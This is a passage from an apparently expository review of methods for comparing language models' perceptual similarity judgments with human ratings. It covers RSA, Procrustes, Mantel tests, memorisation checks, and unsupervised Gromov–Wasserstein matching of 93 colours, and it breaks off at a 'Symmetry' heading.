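Multidimensional scaling (MDS) maps show where two matrices differ, but they are approximations. No map, however many dimensions it has, can reproduce the six human values in the table exactly. Red and orange are only 0.2 apart, but green is 0.15 closer to orange than to red, and blue is 0.1 closer to red than to orange. To fit those distances, green and blue would have to lie far out on opposite sides, at least 1.0 apart, but people rated them 0.5 apart. A two-dimensional map can keep the six values in order, but its distances no longer match the ratings.

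Published maps often involve further choices. Marjieh and colleagues obtained GPT-3's pitch helix from a smoothed matrix, in which they replaced each rating with the average for all pairs of tones the same interval apart. This makes the octave pattern clearer but removes any differences among pairs with the same interval. For their GPT-4 colour wheel, they had the model rate 23 colours, made up of Ekman's 14 and new ones between them, so part of that map has no human ratings. Both maps show a familiar shape in the models' answers, but neither measures how closely that shape matches the human one.

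Procrustes comparison measures how closely two maps line up. It centres them on the same point, usually rescales them to the same size, and then applies to one map the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², the sum of squared distances between matching items in maps X and Y. The remaining distance is the misfit, and a researcher can see which items contribute most to it. The maps' original position, orientation and overall size don't affect the result, and neither does any information lost when multidimensional scaling (MDS) produced them. The researcher must also choose how many dimensions to keep. Kawakita and colleagues kept three, and used the rotation only to draw the human and GPT-4 maps together after pairing the colours without labels.

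Both RSA and Procrustes mainly reflect the overall layout. Each of 93 colours has 92 partners, but only a handful are close neighbours, so most of the score comes from colours that are easy to tell apart. Counting shared nearest neighbours, as Wang and colleagues did with captions and pictures, measures local agreement but can't detect whether the neighbourhoods are in the right places.

### Matching ratings without matching relations

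A model can match people's ratings better than it matches the relations between items. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* found this for sentences. Students and several models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. The study measured the match in ratings by correlating the students' and models' average ratings for each type of sentence, such as idioms or slang. It measured the match in relations using RSA on the distances between individual sentences, each described by its 40 ratings.

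With the more detailed of two prompts, GPT-4 scored 0.76 on ratings and 0.64 on RSA, and the small model Mistral-7B scored 0.69 and 0.49. Both scored higher on ratings than on RSA, but Llama-3.2-3B did the reverse with the simpler prompt, scoring only 0.31 on ratings and 0.49 on RSA.

One likely cause of the gap is that some questions get high ratings for almost any sentence. A model that has learned this will match the average ratings fairly well, but the pattern won't help it match the distances between sentences, which cancel out whatever the sentences have in common. Sensory ratings can produce the same effect. People rate most concepts higher for sight than for taste, so a model that reproduced only this difference would still do reasonably well in a correlation that pooled the senses.

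Noise is another possible cause, because averages over many sentences are steadier than distances between single sentences. The paper seems to put agreement between groups of human raters on the distances at 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another, so it is hard to tell how much noise matters here.

### Testing against chance

An ordinary significance test treats every pair as a separate piece of evidence. With 93 colours there are 4,278 pairs, and each colour appears in 92 of them. If a model misreads one hex code, 92 of its ratings go wrong together, so the evidence is much weaker than it would be from 4,278 independent ratings.

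The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967, deals with this by shuffling items instead of pairs. The researcher randomly reassigns the colour labels in one matrix, moving each colour's row and column together, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows what correlations to expect when the labels carry no information. If K shuffles produce b correlations at least as high as the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1). Cacioli used 10,000 shuffles to test the spacing of numbers inside Llama and Mistral.

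In the four-colour example, the six values have 720 possible orders, and only 6 of them would give a Spearman correlation of 0.94 or more, so a test that treated the pairs as independent would give p = 0.008. But four colours have only 24 possible labellings, and the correct one gives the highest score, so the Mantel p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest possible with four colours. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at 7 items, and their software requires 20. The loudness and taste data that Marjieh and colleagues used have 8 and 10 items, respectively.

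A significant result means only that the two matrices are related somehow. Nili and colleagues point out that this is a very low bar. Almost any sensible way of ordering colours would produce a significant result.

Shuffling also gives the score expected by chance, which is above zero for some measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance score of some measures used on hidden states, including a popular kernel measure called CKA, rises as the number of values in each hidden state grows relative to the number of items. For shared nearest neighbours, the chance score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours counted and n is the number of items, so counting 10 neighbours among 101 items gives an expected overlap of 10% by chance.

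Searching for the best result raises the chance level further. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be high even if the models have nothing in common. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search in every shuffle and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maximums. They applied such corrections to the claim that vision and language models come to represent the world more similarly as they grow. The trend largely disappeared for measures of overall layout, but a significant overlap in nearest neighbours remained. A study that tried several prompts and reported the best result would need the same kind of correction.

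### What a confidence interval covers

GPT-4's judgments of spoken consonants have a correlation of 0.57 with people's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.59. The interval for the reliability of the human ratings is far wider (0.53 to 0.73) because Marjieh and colleagues calculated it differently, by resampling the participants. For GPT-4's score, they resampled the model's ten answers to each question 1,000 times and correlated each new average with the same human ratings of the same consonants.

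GPT-4's interval therefore shows how much its score would change if someone asked it the same questions again. It doesn't measure how much the score would change with another 64 listeners or with other consonants. The narrow intervals for the other senses, including 0.84 to 0.85 for colour, have the same limitation.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) explains that resampling people supports conclusions about similar people, resampling stimuli supports conclusions about similar stimuli, and conclusions about both require resampling both. To resample 14 colours, the researcher draws 14 at random with replacement, so some colours appear more than once, and then leaves out any comparison of a colour with itself.

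Doing both at once needs a correction. Let S be the variance due to the choice of people, C the variance due to the choice of stimuli, and N the variance due to measurement noise. Repeating the whole experiment would give a variance of about S + C + N. Resampling only people gives about S + N, because the noise comes along with them, and resampling only stimuli gives C + N. Resampling both gives S + C + 3N, which counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues therefore combine the three results:

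2[(S + N) + (C + N)] − (S + C + 3N) = S + C + N

Resampling the stimuli still assumes that they are a fair sample of the ones the researcher cares about. Ekman's single-wavelength lights include no pinks or browns, so resampling them can't show how well a model would match human judgments of those colors.

### What a score needs beside it

Even a precise and significant correlation is hard to interpret without a comparison like the CIELAB one described earlier. Kawakita and colleagues also tested a cruder formula, the distance between the red, green and blue values of two hex codes. It correlated with people's judgments at 0.60, almost as high as GPT-3.5's 0.62, so GPT-3.5's score isn't evidence that it learned more about colour than the codes already contain. The averaged judgments of people with red-green colour blindness correlated at only 0.57 with those of people with typical vision,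 so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a system sees colours more as people do.

For pitch, the natural baseline is the difference in log frequency, which makes every octave the same size. People generally judge tones as less similar the further apart they are on this scale, and a program can reproduce that decline from the ratio of the two frequencies. The baseline can't reproduce the extra similarity of tones an octave apart, which Marjieh and colleagues found in both the models' ratings and people's. But only 13 of their 300 pairs are exactly an octave apart, so this effect contributes little to GPT-4's correlation of 0.92. Measuring how much GPT-4 adds to the baseline would require the correlation for log frequency alone.

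Cacioli's results show that a wrong theory can still score fairly well. For numbers in Llama, logarithmic spacing correlated with the distances between hidden states at 0.93 to 0.96 in the best layers. Linear spacing fits much worse but still reached 0.51 to 0.69, since 1 is closer to 2 than to 1,000 under both theories. A study that tested only the linear theory could have reported a respectable correlation for it.

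Systems that should score poorly can also serve as baselines. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared speech models with a known acoustic map of vowels, based on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, in 15 languages. Trained speech and audio models had a typical RSA score of 0.90. Simple sound features that involve no learning scored 0.85, networks with random weights 0.50, and a vision model never trained on sound 0.33. A score of 0.5 would therefore not be evidence of learning, and training adds only about 0.05 over simple features.

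### The choice of items

Khaous and Wisniewski's main finding is that the choice of items affects the result more than the choice of measure. They drew random sets of five from 28 English vowel categories and recalculated the advantage of trained models over simple sound features. The advantage was 0.055, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two such sets. Using more categories, up to all 28, barely changed the average advantage but made the ranking of systems more stable. Rankings from two random sets of 14 categories correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.54 for sets of five.

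Merging the 28 categories into 12 broader ones raised the six weakest systems' scores by 0.12 on average and the six strongest systems' by only 0.03, which narrowed the gap between them. If the same is true of colours, a poor model would score nearly as well as an excellent one on a few clearly different hues, and 93 finely spaced colours would be a better test.

The choice of measure had a smaller but not negligible effect. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked all 27 systems similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, but much of that agreement came from separating trained systems from deliberately bad ones. Among the 16 trained systems and simple features, tested on English alone, the RSA and Procrustes rankings correlated at only 0.64.

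All three measures can miss differences between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed some of them to make their internal units specialise in single digits. Compared with ordinary networks, the specialised ones scored 0.961 on RSA and 0.941 on Procrustes. Ordinary networks scored 0.958 and 0.950 against one another, so neither measure distinguished the two kinds. Both kinds recognised about 98.5% of normal digits, but the specialised networks recognised 28% of heavily blurred digits, while the ordinary ones recognised 32%.

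## Similarity ratings in six senses

The best-known comparison across several senses is by Marjieh and colleagues, who had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate similarity in pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and timbre. Timbre is the quality that makes a clarinet and a trumpet sound different on the same note. The models agreed closely with people on pitch, loudness and colour, but much less on consonants, taste and timbre.

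### The six datasets

Marjieh and colleagues collected the pitch and consonant ratings themselves and took the other human data from earlier research. For pitch, listeners compared 25 tones, one for each semitone over the two octaves above middle C. For consonants, they compared recordings of a man and a woman making sounds such as the b in "bay" and the th in "they".

The colour ratings are Ekman's from 1954. The loudness data come from a 1978 experiment by Kornbrot, and the taste data from a 1999 experiment by Hettinger and colleagues. The ten tastes included salt, sugar, monosodium glutamate and bitter quinine, as well as mixtures such as acid with sugar. The timbre data come from Esling and colleagues, who in 2018 combined 1,217 judgments of 12 instruments from five earlier publications.

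Each model rated every pair ten times, and Marjieh and colleagues correlated its average ratings with the human data. The table shows the best model for each sense. The intervals reflect only the variation in a model's repeated answers.

| Sense | Items | Pairs | Best model | Correlation with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 300 | GPT-4 | 0.92 (0.91–0.92) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 28 | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) |
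| Colour | 14 colours | 91 | GPT-4 | 0.84 (0.84–0.85) |
| Consonants | 16 consonants | 120 | GPT-4 | 0.57 (0.56–0.59) |
| Taste | 10 tastes | 45 | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 (0.48–0.61) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 66 | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 (0.40–0.44) |

The three senses with the highest scores are also the three whose stimuli the prompts described with numbers: frequencies, decibels and hex codes. A model can tell from the numbers alone that 440 hertz is closer to 466 than to 880, but the names "oboe" and "bassoon" don't indicate how similar the two instruments sound. The ranking may depend as much on how researchers can write a stimulus down as on how much people write about each sense.

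GPT-4 beat the average of the two older models by 0.16 for pitch, 0.15 for colour, 0.14 for consonants and 0.16 for taste, but showed no such gain for loudness or timbre. Unlike the older models, GPT-4 was trained on images, but Marjieh and colleagues attribute the gains to richer training on text, because training on images should have improved colour more than the other senses. That is a reasonable guess, but GPT-4 differs from the older models in too many ways for the comparison to confirm it.

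The taste scores also differed widely between models. GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 and GPT-4 scored no higher. Since GPT-4 still beat the average by 0.16, GPT-3 can have scored at most about 0.2.

### The octave peak, the spiral and the colour wheel

To look for the octave effect, Marjieh and colleagues averaged the ratings of all pairs of tones the same number of semitones apart. In both the human and the model data, similarity fell as the interval between tones grew, but jumped at 12 semitones, or one octave.

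When the models received the exact frequencies of musical notes, they tended to exaggerate this pattern compared with people. This is probably because they learned about octaves from writing about music, in which notes an octave apart share a letter name and count as versions of the same note. But *Octave equivalence*, which reports two large experiments on the similarity of pairs of tones, describes the resemblance between such notes as very hard for listeners to hear in many contexts.

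The effect may also depend on musical experience. Jacoby and colleagues (2019), in *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing*, asked people to sing back tones, some of which were outside their singing range. Participants in the United States tended to sing a note one or more whole octaves away from the original, musicians more so than non-musicians, but participants from an Amazonian group did not. *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music, Drives the Emergence of Chroma Equivalence in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the effect in artificial networks to training in music rather than to exposure alone. A language model's octave peak therefore matches what people trained in Western music say about octaves, which may differ from what most people hear.

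The pitch spiral is mostly another way of showing the octave peak, so it adds little separate evidence. Marjieh and colleagues drew it from the smoothed version of GPT-3's ratings described earlier. If similarity in a smoothed table falls with distance but rises again at 12 semitones, the map has to bend back on itself once per octave. They also judged the spiral's shape by eye. A measure called Helicality now scores how closely a set of points fits an ideal helix, and *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) applies it to the internal states of models trained on music.

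GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel, although hex codes already contain part of that structure. Its consonant ratings produced a map that places consonants made in the same part of the mouth close together, which is how phonetics textbooks classify them. GPT-4 also used phonetic terms when Marjieh and colleagues asked it to explain its ratings. Of its explanations for consonants, 78% contained the word "articulation" and 51% contained "fricative", the technical term for sounds such as f and s. For pitch, its explanations mentioned the octave for 10 of the 13 pairs that were an octave apart.

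A model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it arrived at a rating, but these explanations are consistent with a model applying what it has read about phonetics and music theory. Such a model would still be evidence that text contains perceptual information, though that information would come largely from experts who studied perception and wrote down what they found.

### Is GPT-4 on par with people?

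Marjieh and colleagues base this claim on pitch and consonants, the two senses for which they could calculate reliability. For pitch, GPT-4's correlation of 0.92 is slightly below the reliability of 0.95, so a second panel of listeners would have predicted the first panel's averages a little better than GPT-4 did. A noise-free predictor would reach about 0.97, and relative to that ceiling GPT-4 accounted for 89% of the variance that any model could explain.

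The claim is weaker for consonants. Their reliability is only 0.63 and, as calculated earlier, GPT-4 left about half of the explainable variance unaccounted for. Reliability was low because listeners agreed less about consonants, not because there were too few ratings. Each pair of consonants received about twice as many ratings as each pair of tones. The task may have contributed to the disagreement, because listeners had to compare a man's voice with a woman's while ignoring how high each voice was.

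One person is a much easier standard to beat than a panel. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse, with about 15 ratings per pair for pitch and 29 for consonants, suggests that a single listener's ratings would correlate with the panel's averages at only about 0.7 for pitch and 0.2 for consonants. GPT-4 therefore predicts the average judgment much better than a typical individual does. A researcher who wants to replace a panel of raters could reasonably find that impressive, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 has captured everything the listeners agree on.

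The paper does not report reliability for the other four senses. The score of 0.42 for timbre could reflect a poor model, noisy human data or both.

### Memorised data

Four of the six sets of human data were published before OpenAI trained these models. Siedenburg and Saitis (2023) asked in *The language of sounds unheard* whether GPT-3's training data might have included the loudness and timbre data, and whether this could have raised its scores.

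For timbre and taste, memorisation can't have helped much, because a model that had memorised the human data would have scored far above 0.42 or 0.54. For colour, Ekman's table lists wavelengths, but the models received hex codes, so to use it they would have had to match each code to a wavelength. GPT-4 also did well on the 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used, which can't have come from Ekman's table. Loudness is the most doubtful case, because the data are old, the score is high and there is no comparable check.

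Pitch required a different check because the tones had the standard frequencies of musical notes, which appear in many published tables. Although the human ratings were new, a model could have matched each frequency to its note and applied music theory. Marjieh and colleagues therefore shifted the frequencies at random by a tenth of a semitone, which moves the A at 440 hertz by about 2.5 hertz. GPT-4's correlation with the human ratings rose to 0.95, while GPT-3's was 0.86 and GPT-3.5's was 0.89.

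The older models gained the most from the shift, rising from an average of about 0.76, inferred from GPT-4's lead in the original test, to about 0.88. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that the exact note frequencies had led the models to exaggerate. If so, recognising the notes made the models' ratings less like people's.

The shift rules out a model that succeeds only when it finds the exact frequency in a table. A model could still succeed by rounding to the nearest note, because neighbouring notes are a semitone apart and every shifted frequency is still closest to its original note. It could also succeed by calculating from the ratio of the two frequencies, because shifts this small barely change that ratio.

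### Arithmetic on codes and numbers

GPT-4 could rate the similarity of two colours simply by calculating the distance between their hex codes. Marjieh and colleagues tested whether it did so by giving it the same colours in other forms.

GPT-4 scored 0.84 when given colour codes and 0.79 when given names instead, such as "azure", "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge". This shows that it doesn't need to see the codes to score nearly as well, and that any direct calculation on them adds only a little. But the names came from an online tool that matches codes to names, so a model that had learned a similar list could turn each name back into an approximate code and calculate from that.

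Marjieh and colleagues showed patches of the 14 colours to 17 people, who suggested descriptive tags and rated those that others had suggested. GPT-4 received only the list of surviving tags for each colour, and its similarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.53. A calculation on colour codes can hardly explain this result, because word associations are harder to convert into codes. People's associations with a colour therefore carry some information about which colours look alike, although much less than a precise name does. The procedure didn't remove colour words from the tags, so some of the correlation may come from tags that named the colour.

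GPT-4 gave similar results with two other sets of coordinates, CIELAB and the related CIELUV, and its ratings still reproduced the colour wheel. Its success therefore doesn't depend on hex notation. It could still be calculating similarity from the coordinates, however, and the change may even make this more effective, since CIELAB distances alone predict human judgments fairly well.

GPT-4 scored 0.77 when it was given pictures of the colours instead of written descriptions. The descriptions therefore do not seem to have lowered its score, although Marjieh and colleagues used a slightly different procedure for the pictures, as described earlier.

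A model could score very well on loudness just by subtracting one decibel value from the other. If the eight tones are evenly spaced, half a decibel apart, and the similarity calculated from people's confusions halves with each step, the difference in decibels has a correlation of −0.90 with similarity over the 28 pairs. If similarity fell by 30% or 70% per step instead, the correlation would be −0.96 or −0.81. Subtraction might therefore give about as strong a correlation as GPT-3.5's 0.89. The main paper doesn't compare the models with the numerical difference for either loudness or pitch. Unlike pitch, loudness has no octave peak that subtraction would miss, so the high score for loudness is very weak evidence of what the model learned from language.

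A program could also rate the similarity of tastes from the words in their labels, without any information about taste. The ten labels include "sugar", "salt-sugar", "acid-sugar" and "quinine-sugar", and the two labels share a word in 11 of the 45 pairs. The program could rate those pairs as similar and all the others as different. Replacing the labels with descriptions that share no words would be a useful control.

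### Newer models on colour, pitch and taste

Repeating the study with current models would not support the same conclusions. Marjieh and colleagues published their data online, including the pitch and consonant ratings that could not have been in earlier models' training data, so a newer model may have been trained on all six sets of human ratings. A fair replication would need new human ratings. Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 addresses related questions instead, often using recordings or images in place of written descriptions.

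For colour, *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* showed models three patches side by side and asked whether the first differed more from the second or from the third. GPT-5.4 answered 22 of 24 questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 21, and four versions of the open model Qwen3-VL answered 18 or 19, while guessing would give 12. The correct answers came from a formula that predicts how different two colours look to people, so the results suggest fairly good agreement with people but don't measure it directly. With only 24 questions, the one-question gap among the three leading models is weak evidence of a real difference.

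In four of the benchmark's questions, a simple distance between red, green and blue values gives a different answer from the formula, and no model consistently followed the simple distance. The results show no sign of this kind of arithmetic shortcut, but four questions are too few to rule it out.

Familiar stimuli did help some of the models on another task, estimating the colour temperature of the light in an image (low for a warm, orange light and high for a bluish one). The images showed a standard 24-colour photography chart. When the researchers replaced the chart's colours with random ones, GPT-5.4's average error rose from 715 to 1,417 kelvins and Gemini's from 1,056 to 1,793, while Claude's fell from 978 to 752. So models can have seen the stimuli before even when the human data are new, and they differ in how much they rely on that familiarity.

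The closest newer evidence on taste comes from *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026), which built maps from language models' hidden states. The basic tastes and their mixtures were arranged in broadly the same order as on the human map. The match was weaker for individual pairs, and it varied more from layer to layer than it did for the other senses. This is consistent with the moderate score for taste in the rating task. There seems to be no comparable follow-up for loudness.

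### Timbre

Siedenburg and Saitis avoided the problem of memorised data by using human ratings published in early 2023, after ChatGPT's training data ended. For those ratings, 540 people had judged notes from eight orchestral instruments, each in a low, middle and high register, on 20 scales such as "deep, thick, heavy" and "woody". Siedenburg and Saitis gave ChatGPT only the names of the instruments and registers and asked for the same ratings in 50 separate chats, four of which they discarded.

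ChatGPT's average ratings correlated with people's on 12 of the 20 scales. Correlations were strongest for "deep, thick, heavy" (0.86) and "sparkling, brilliant, bright" (0.81), which correspond to pitch height and brightness, two of the most noticeable properties of musical sound. ChatGPT's ratings did not reliably agree with people's on scales such as "muted, veiled".

The two sets of ratings also differed in how the scales related to one another. Siedenburg and Saitis used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain many ratings. They found three dimensions for both people and ChatGPT, but the two sets of dimensions correlated at −0.07, no better than chance. This correlation may understate the similarity, because the axes were set separately in each analysis, and two similar arrangements can look unrelated when their axes point in different directions. Even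 so, it is consistent with the low timbre score in the study by Marjieh and colleagues, and both results suggest that these models could reproduce the best-known facts about instruments but not how their sounds compare overall.

On one scale, "brassy, metallic", ChatGPT's ratings were highly consistent from chat to chat, with a typical correlation of 0.72, while the correlation between one person's ratings and another's was close to zero. A model may learn a firm stereotype from text of which instruments sound brassy, even though listeners do not agree.

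An instrument's name gives a model only limited information about timbre. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) combines 21 sets of human timbre ratings, covering 334 sounds and 2,614 pairs. One set consists of 15 clarinet sounds, which would all have the same name in a text prompt. Others include artificial hybrids that combine features of two instruments and have no ordinary name.

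Tian and colleagues therefore worked from the recordings. They turned each sound into a list of numbers in 18 ways, some using simple acoustic measurements and most using trained audio models, and compared the distances between these lists with people's similarity ratings. The closest matches came from "style" measures, borrowed from software that copies the style of one picture onto another. These record which features of a sound tend to occur together and ignore when they occur. Style measures clearly beat the others when applied to CLAP, a model trained to match recordings with written descriptions, and to a network that Tian and colleagues had trained to work out a synthesiser's settings from its sound. So some audio models contain useful information about how alike two instruments sound to people. Tian and colleagues did not ask any model for a rating, so their study doesn't show whether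 a model that can talk about sounds would use that information.

### Speech

Work on spoken sounds suggests that models have difficulty both reading about sounds and hearing them, for different reasons. *Phun-Bench* (2026) tested how well models judge which Chinese words sound alike. Chinese characters are a poor guide to pronunciation, so a model has to know how each one sounds. When the words were written in characters, models that answered directly did badly. Models that reasoned first did somewhat better but were still generally below human level, except when the words they had to tell apart differed only in tone. Scores improved when the words were written in pinyin, which spells out their pronunciation in Latin letters.

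The reasoning models seemed to split each syllable into parts and compare the parts, whereas people usually judge by intuition. GPT-4's references to articulation and fricatives suggest that it used a similar method for English consonants. This method works well when the notation records the relevant difference.

The difficulty remains when models hear the words. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept speech as input, using a well-known link between sound and shape. Most people feel that the invented word "bouba" suits a rounded shape and "kiki" a pointed one. The researchers played the models 536 other invented words and asked how rounded and how pointed each one sounded, on scales from 1 to 7. Human listeners had already rated the same recordings.

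The best model, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.47 with the human ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.39 and GPT-Audio-1.5 scored 0.23, while three of the eight models showed no significant agreement. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.84, which Tsai and colleagues treat as the highest possible score. But by the reasoning set out earlier, the ceiling is about 0.92, so Qwen3-Omni explained only about a quarter of the explainable variance.

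In the acoustic analysis, people's judgments depended most on spectral tilt, or how quickly the energy in a sound drops off from low frequencies to high ones. Differences in tilt had a correlation of 0.43 with differences in people's judgments, but no more than 0.06 with differences in any model's. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness probably lies in how they represent speech. The information may still be there, since the internal states of the speech models that Khaous and Wisniewski examined closely matched an acoustic map of vowels. A model might encode a difference between two sounds but not use it when answering a question.

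Tsai and colleagues also ran a simpler test, which would have been misleading on its own. They played the models "bouba" and "kiki" and asked whether each sounded rounded or pointed. MiniCPM-o-4.5 matched the usual human answer for "bouba", calling it rounded in 90% of trials, but it also called "kiki" rounded in 84%. Qwen3-Omni answered "rounded" 89% of the time when that option came first and 45% when it came second.

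Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, chose the expected shape every time when asked to match the two words to pictures of shapes. People in the same ten languages did so 81% of the time for "bouba" and 62% for "kiki". As with the octave, the model showed a published effect more strongly than people did. Because Gemini's ratings of unfamiliar words matched people's poorly, Tsai and colleagues think it probably recognised the two famous words and gave the answer associated with each.

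## Matching colours without labels

A correlation between two sets of colour judgments assumes that the model's red corresponds to people's red. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the researchers dropped that assumption because a high correlation can come from broad colour groups alone. They used an algorithm to match the model's colours to people's, and used the labels only to check the matches.

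### How the algorithm pairs the colours

The method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, starts from two dissimilarity matrices, D for people and D′ for the model, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours, far too many to try, so the algorithm adjusts a table of matching probabilities, Γ, with a row for each colour in people's matrix and a column for each colour in the model's. The entry Γ_ik is the weight on pairing colour i with colour k. Every row and every column must add up to 1/93, so all colours count equally, but a colour can divide its weight among several colours in the other matrix.

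The algorithm looks for the table that makes this sum, taken over all i, j, k and l, as small as possible:

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Suppose the table pairs i with k and j with l. These pairings add little to the sum if people rate i and j about as different as the model rates k and l, but a lot if people rate i and j as similar and the model rates k and l as very different.

The search can get stuck on a table that is better than any slight variation on it but is not the best overall. To reduce this risk, the researchers subtracted εH(Γ) from the sum, where H is the table's entropy, which is highest when the weight is spread evenly. A large ε keeps the weight spread out, which makes the search easier, while a small ε allows the table to form definite pairs. The researchers ran the search 500 times, each time with a different ε between 0.0001 and 0.1 and a random starting table. They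 kept the run with the lowest sum, calculated without the entropy term, so the labels played no part in the choice.

Only after that did they calculate the matching rate, the share of rows whose largest entry is in the column for the same colour. Guessing would get 1 colour in 93 right, or 1.08%.

In the earlier four-colour example, one model's judgments were the human ones with red and orange swapped. Pairing red and orange with each other, and green and blue with themselves, gives a sum of 0, compared with 0.0081 for pairing the colours by name. The algorithm would find a perfect fit, but only two of the four colours would match themselves. If the model also swaps green and blue, the fit is still perfect but the matching rate is zero, even though the Pearson correlation was 0.96.

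The method is closely related to correlation. Expanding the square in the sum gives terms containing only D² or only D′², which are the same for every table, so only the products of D and D′ determine which table is best. For one-to-one pairings, the best table is therefore the relabelling of the model's colours that gives the highest Pearson correlation. RSA measures how well the correct labelling fits, while the matching rate depends on whether some other labelling fits better.

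### The results for 93 colours

The human ratings came from an online experiment in which people saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated, from 0 to 7, how different they looked. Each person with typical colour vision judged up to 162 of the pairs, so about 16 people judged each pair. People with red-green deficiency judged 81 pairs each, so only about five people judged each pair. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received hex codes and the same scale, without worked examples, and the researchers averaged five answers per pair.

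| Compared with 426 people with typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 | 11.8% |
| RGB (distance between screen colour values) | 0.60 | 5 | 5.4% |
| 257 people with red-green deficiency | 0.57 | 7 | 7.5% |

GPT-3.5 probably outperformed CIELAB by more than their matching rates show, because its wrong matches tended to be similar colours, while CIELAB's did not.

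It is very unlikely that GPT-4 simply calculated one of the two standard distances from the hex codes, since those distances match so few colours. It could still have made a more elaborate calculation, or converted the codes to colour names and then used information about those names from its training.

Scale alone cannot explain CIELAB's failure either. People may run out of room at the top of the rating scale and give very different and extremely different pairs nearly the same rating. But if CIELAB put all 4,278 pairs in the same order as people did, the correct pairing would still have the lowest sum, however unevenly the distances were stretched. CIELAB must therefore order at least some pairs differently from people, although stretching could then help give a wrong pairing the lowest sum.

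### How small errors affect the match

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, studied how much noise this kind of matching can tolerate. They considered n random points in d dimensions and a copy in which noise moves every point slightly. If the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, matching every point from distances alone requires noise well below n^(−2/d). Matching nearly every point requires noise well below n^(−1/d), roughly the gap between neighbouring points. For 93 points in three dimensions, these limits are about 0.05 and 0.22.

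*Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (2026) restates the limits in terms of ρ, the correlation between the original coordinates and the noisy ones. The squared distances in the two sets then correlate at ρ². Matching all 93 points would require a correlation above about 0.998, and matching nearly all of them would require one above about 0.95. These figures are rough because the theorems apply to very large numbers of points and leave out constant factors. They still suggest that a correlation of 0.9, which would please most researchers, can be too low to match individual colours.

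GPT-4 matched 91.4% of the colours despite a correlation of only 0.77, probably because its errors disrupt matching less than the errors assumed in the theory. In the theory, noise moves a whole point, which changes all its distances together. If GPT-4's ratings were instead a little too high for one pair and a little too low for the next, the errors would lower the correlation but largely cancel out over each colour's 92 partners.

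Simulations support the view that correlation is a poor guide to matching. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) constructed several pairs of structures that all correlated at about 0.7, but their matching rates ranged from nearly perfect to chance.

### Matching people with people

Kawakita and colleagues also used the 93-colour ratings to compare groups of people with one another. They randomly drew two non-overlapping groups of 128 people and matched the groups' colours without labels. They repeated this 20 times for each type of comparison. Besides the usual matching rate, they counted how often the correct colour was among the three or five most likely matches.

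| Groups compared | Most likely partner correct | Correct colour in top 3 | Correct colour in top 5 | Pearson correlation in one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Red-green deficient with red-green deficient | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with red-green deficient | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | |

Only about half of the colours matched between two groups of people with typical vision, compared with 91.4% between GPT-4 and people. These rates rest on different amounts of data, so they don't show that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another. Each group supplied 9,600 ratings, or about two per pair, whereas the researchers compared GPT-4 with the average of all 426 people. The group matrices also came from maps fitted to these sparse ratings. Fitting a map turns noise in the ratings into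 misplaced colours, and the theory predicts that such errors reduce matching the most. A fair standard for GPT-4 would be the matching rate between two panels of 426 people each.

The top-five figures show that when the groups with typical vision missed, the right colour was usually among the next few candidates. Most of their misses were therefore small confusions between neighbouring shades, which count as outright failures in the matching rate.

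The colour-deficient groups matched one another slightly better than the typical groups did, so noisy ratings can't explain why they failed to match people with typical vision. Their maps look broadly normal except that reds and greens lie close together, which is enough to make the matching fail. The two groups also used slightly different rating scales, but this is unlikely to have brought red and green together. GPT-4's colours correlated at 0.67 with those of the colour-deficient group, and only 1 of the 93 matched. GPT-4 therefore answers like someone with typical vision by default, but this result doesn't show how it would answer if asked to play a colour-blind person.

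### Symmetry

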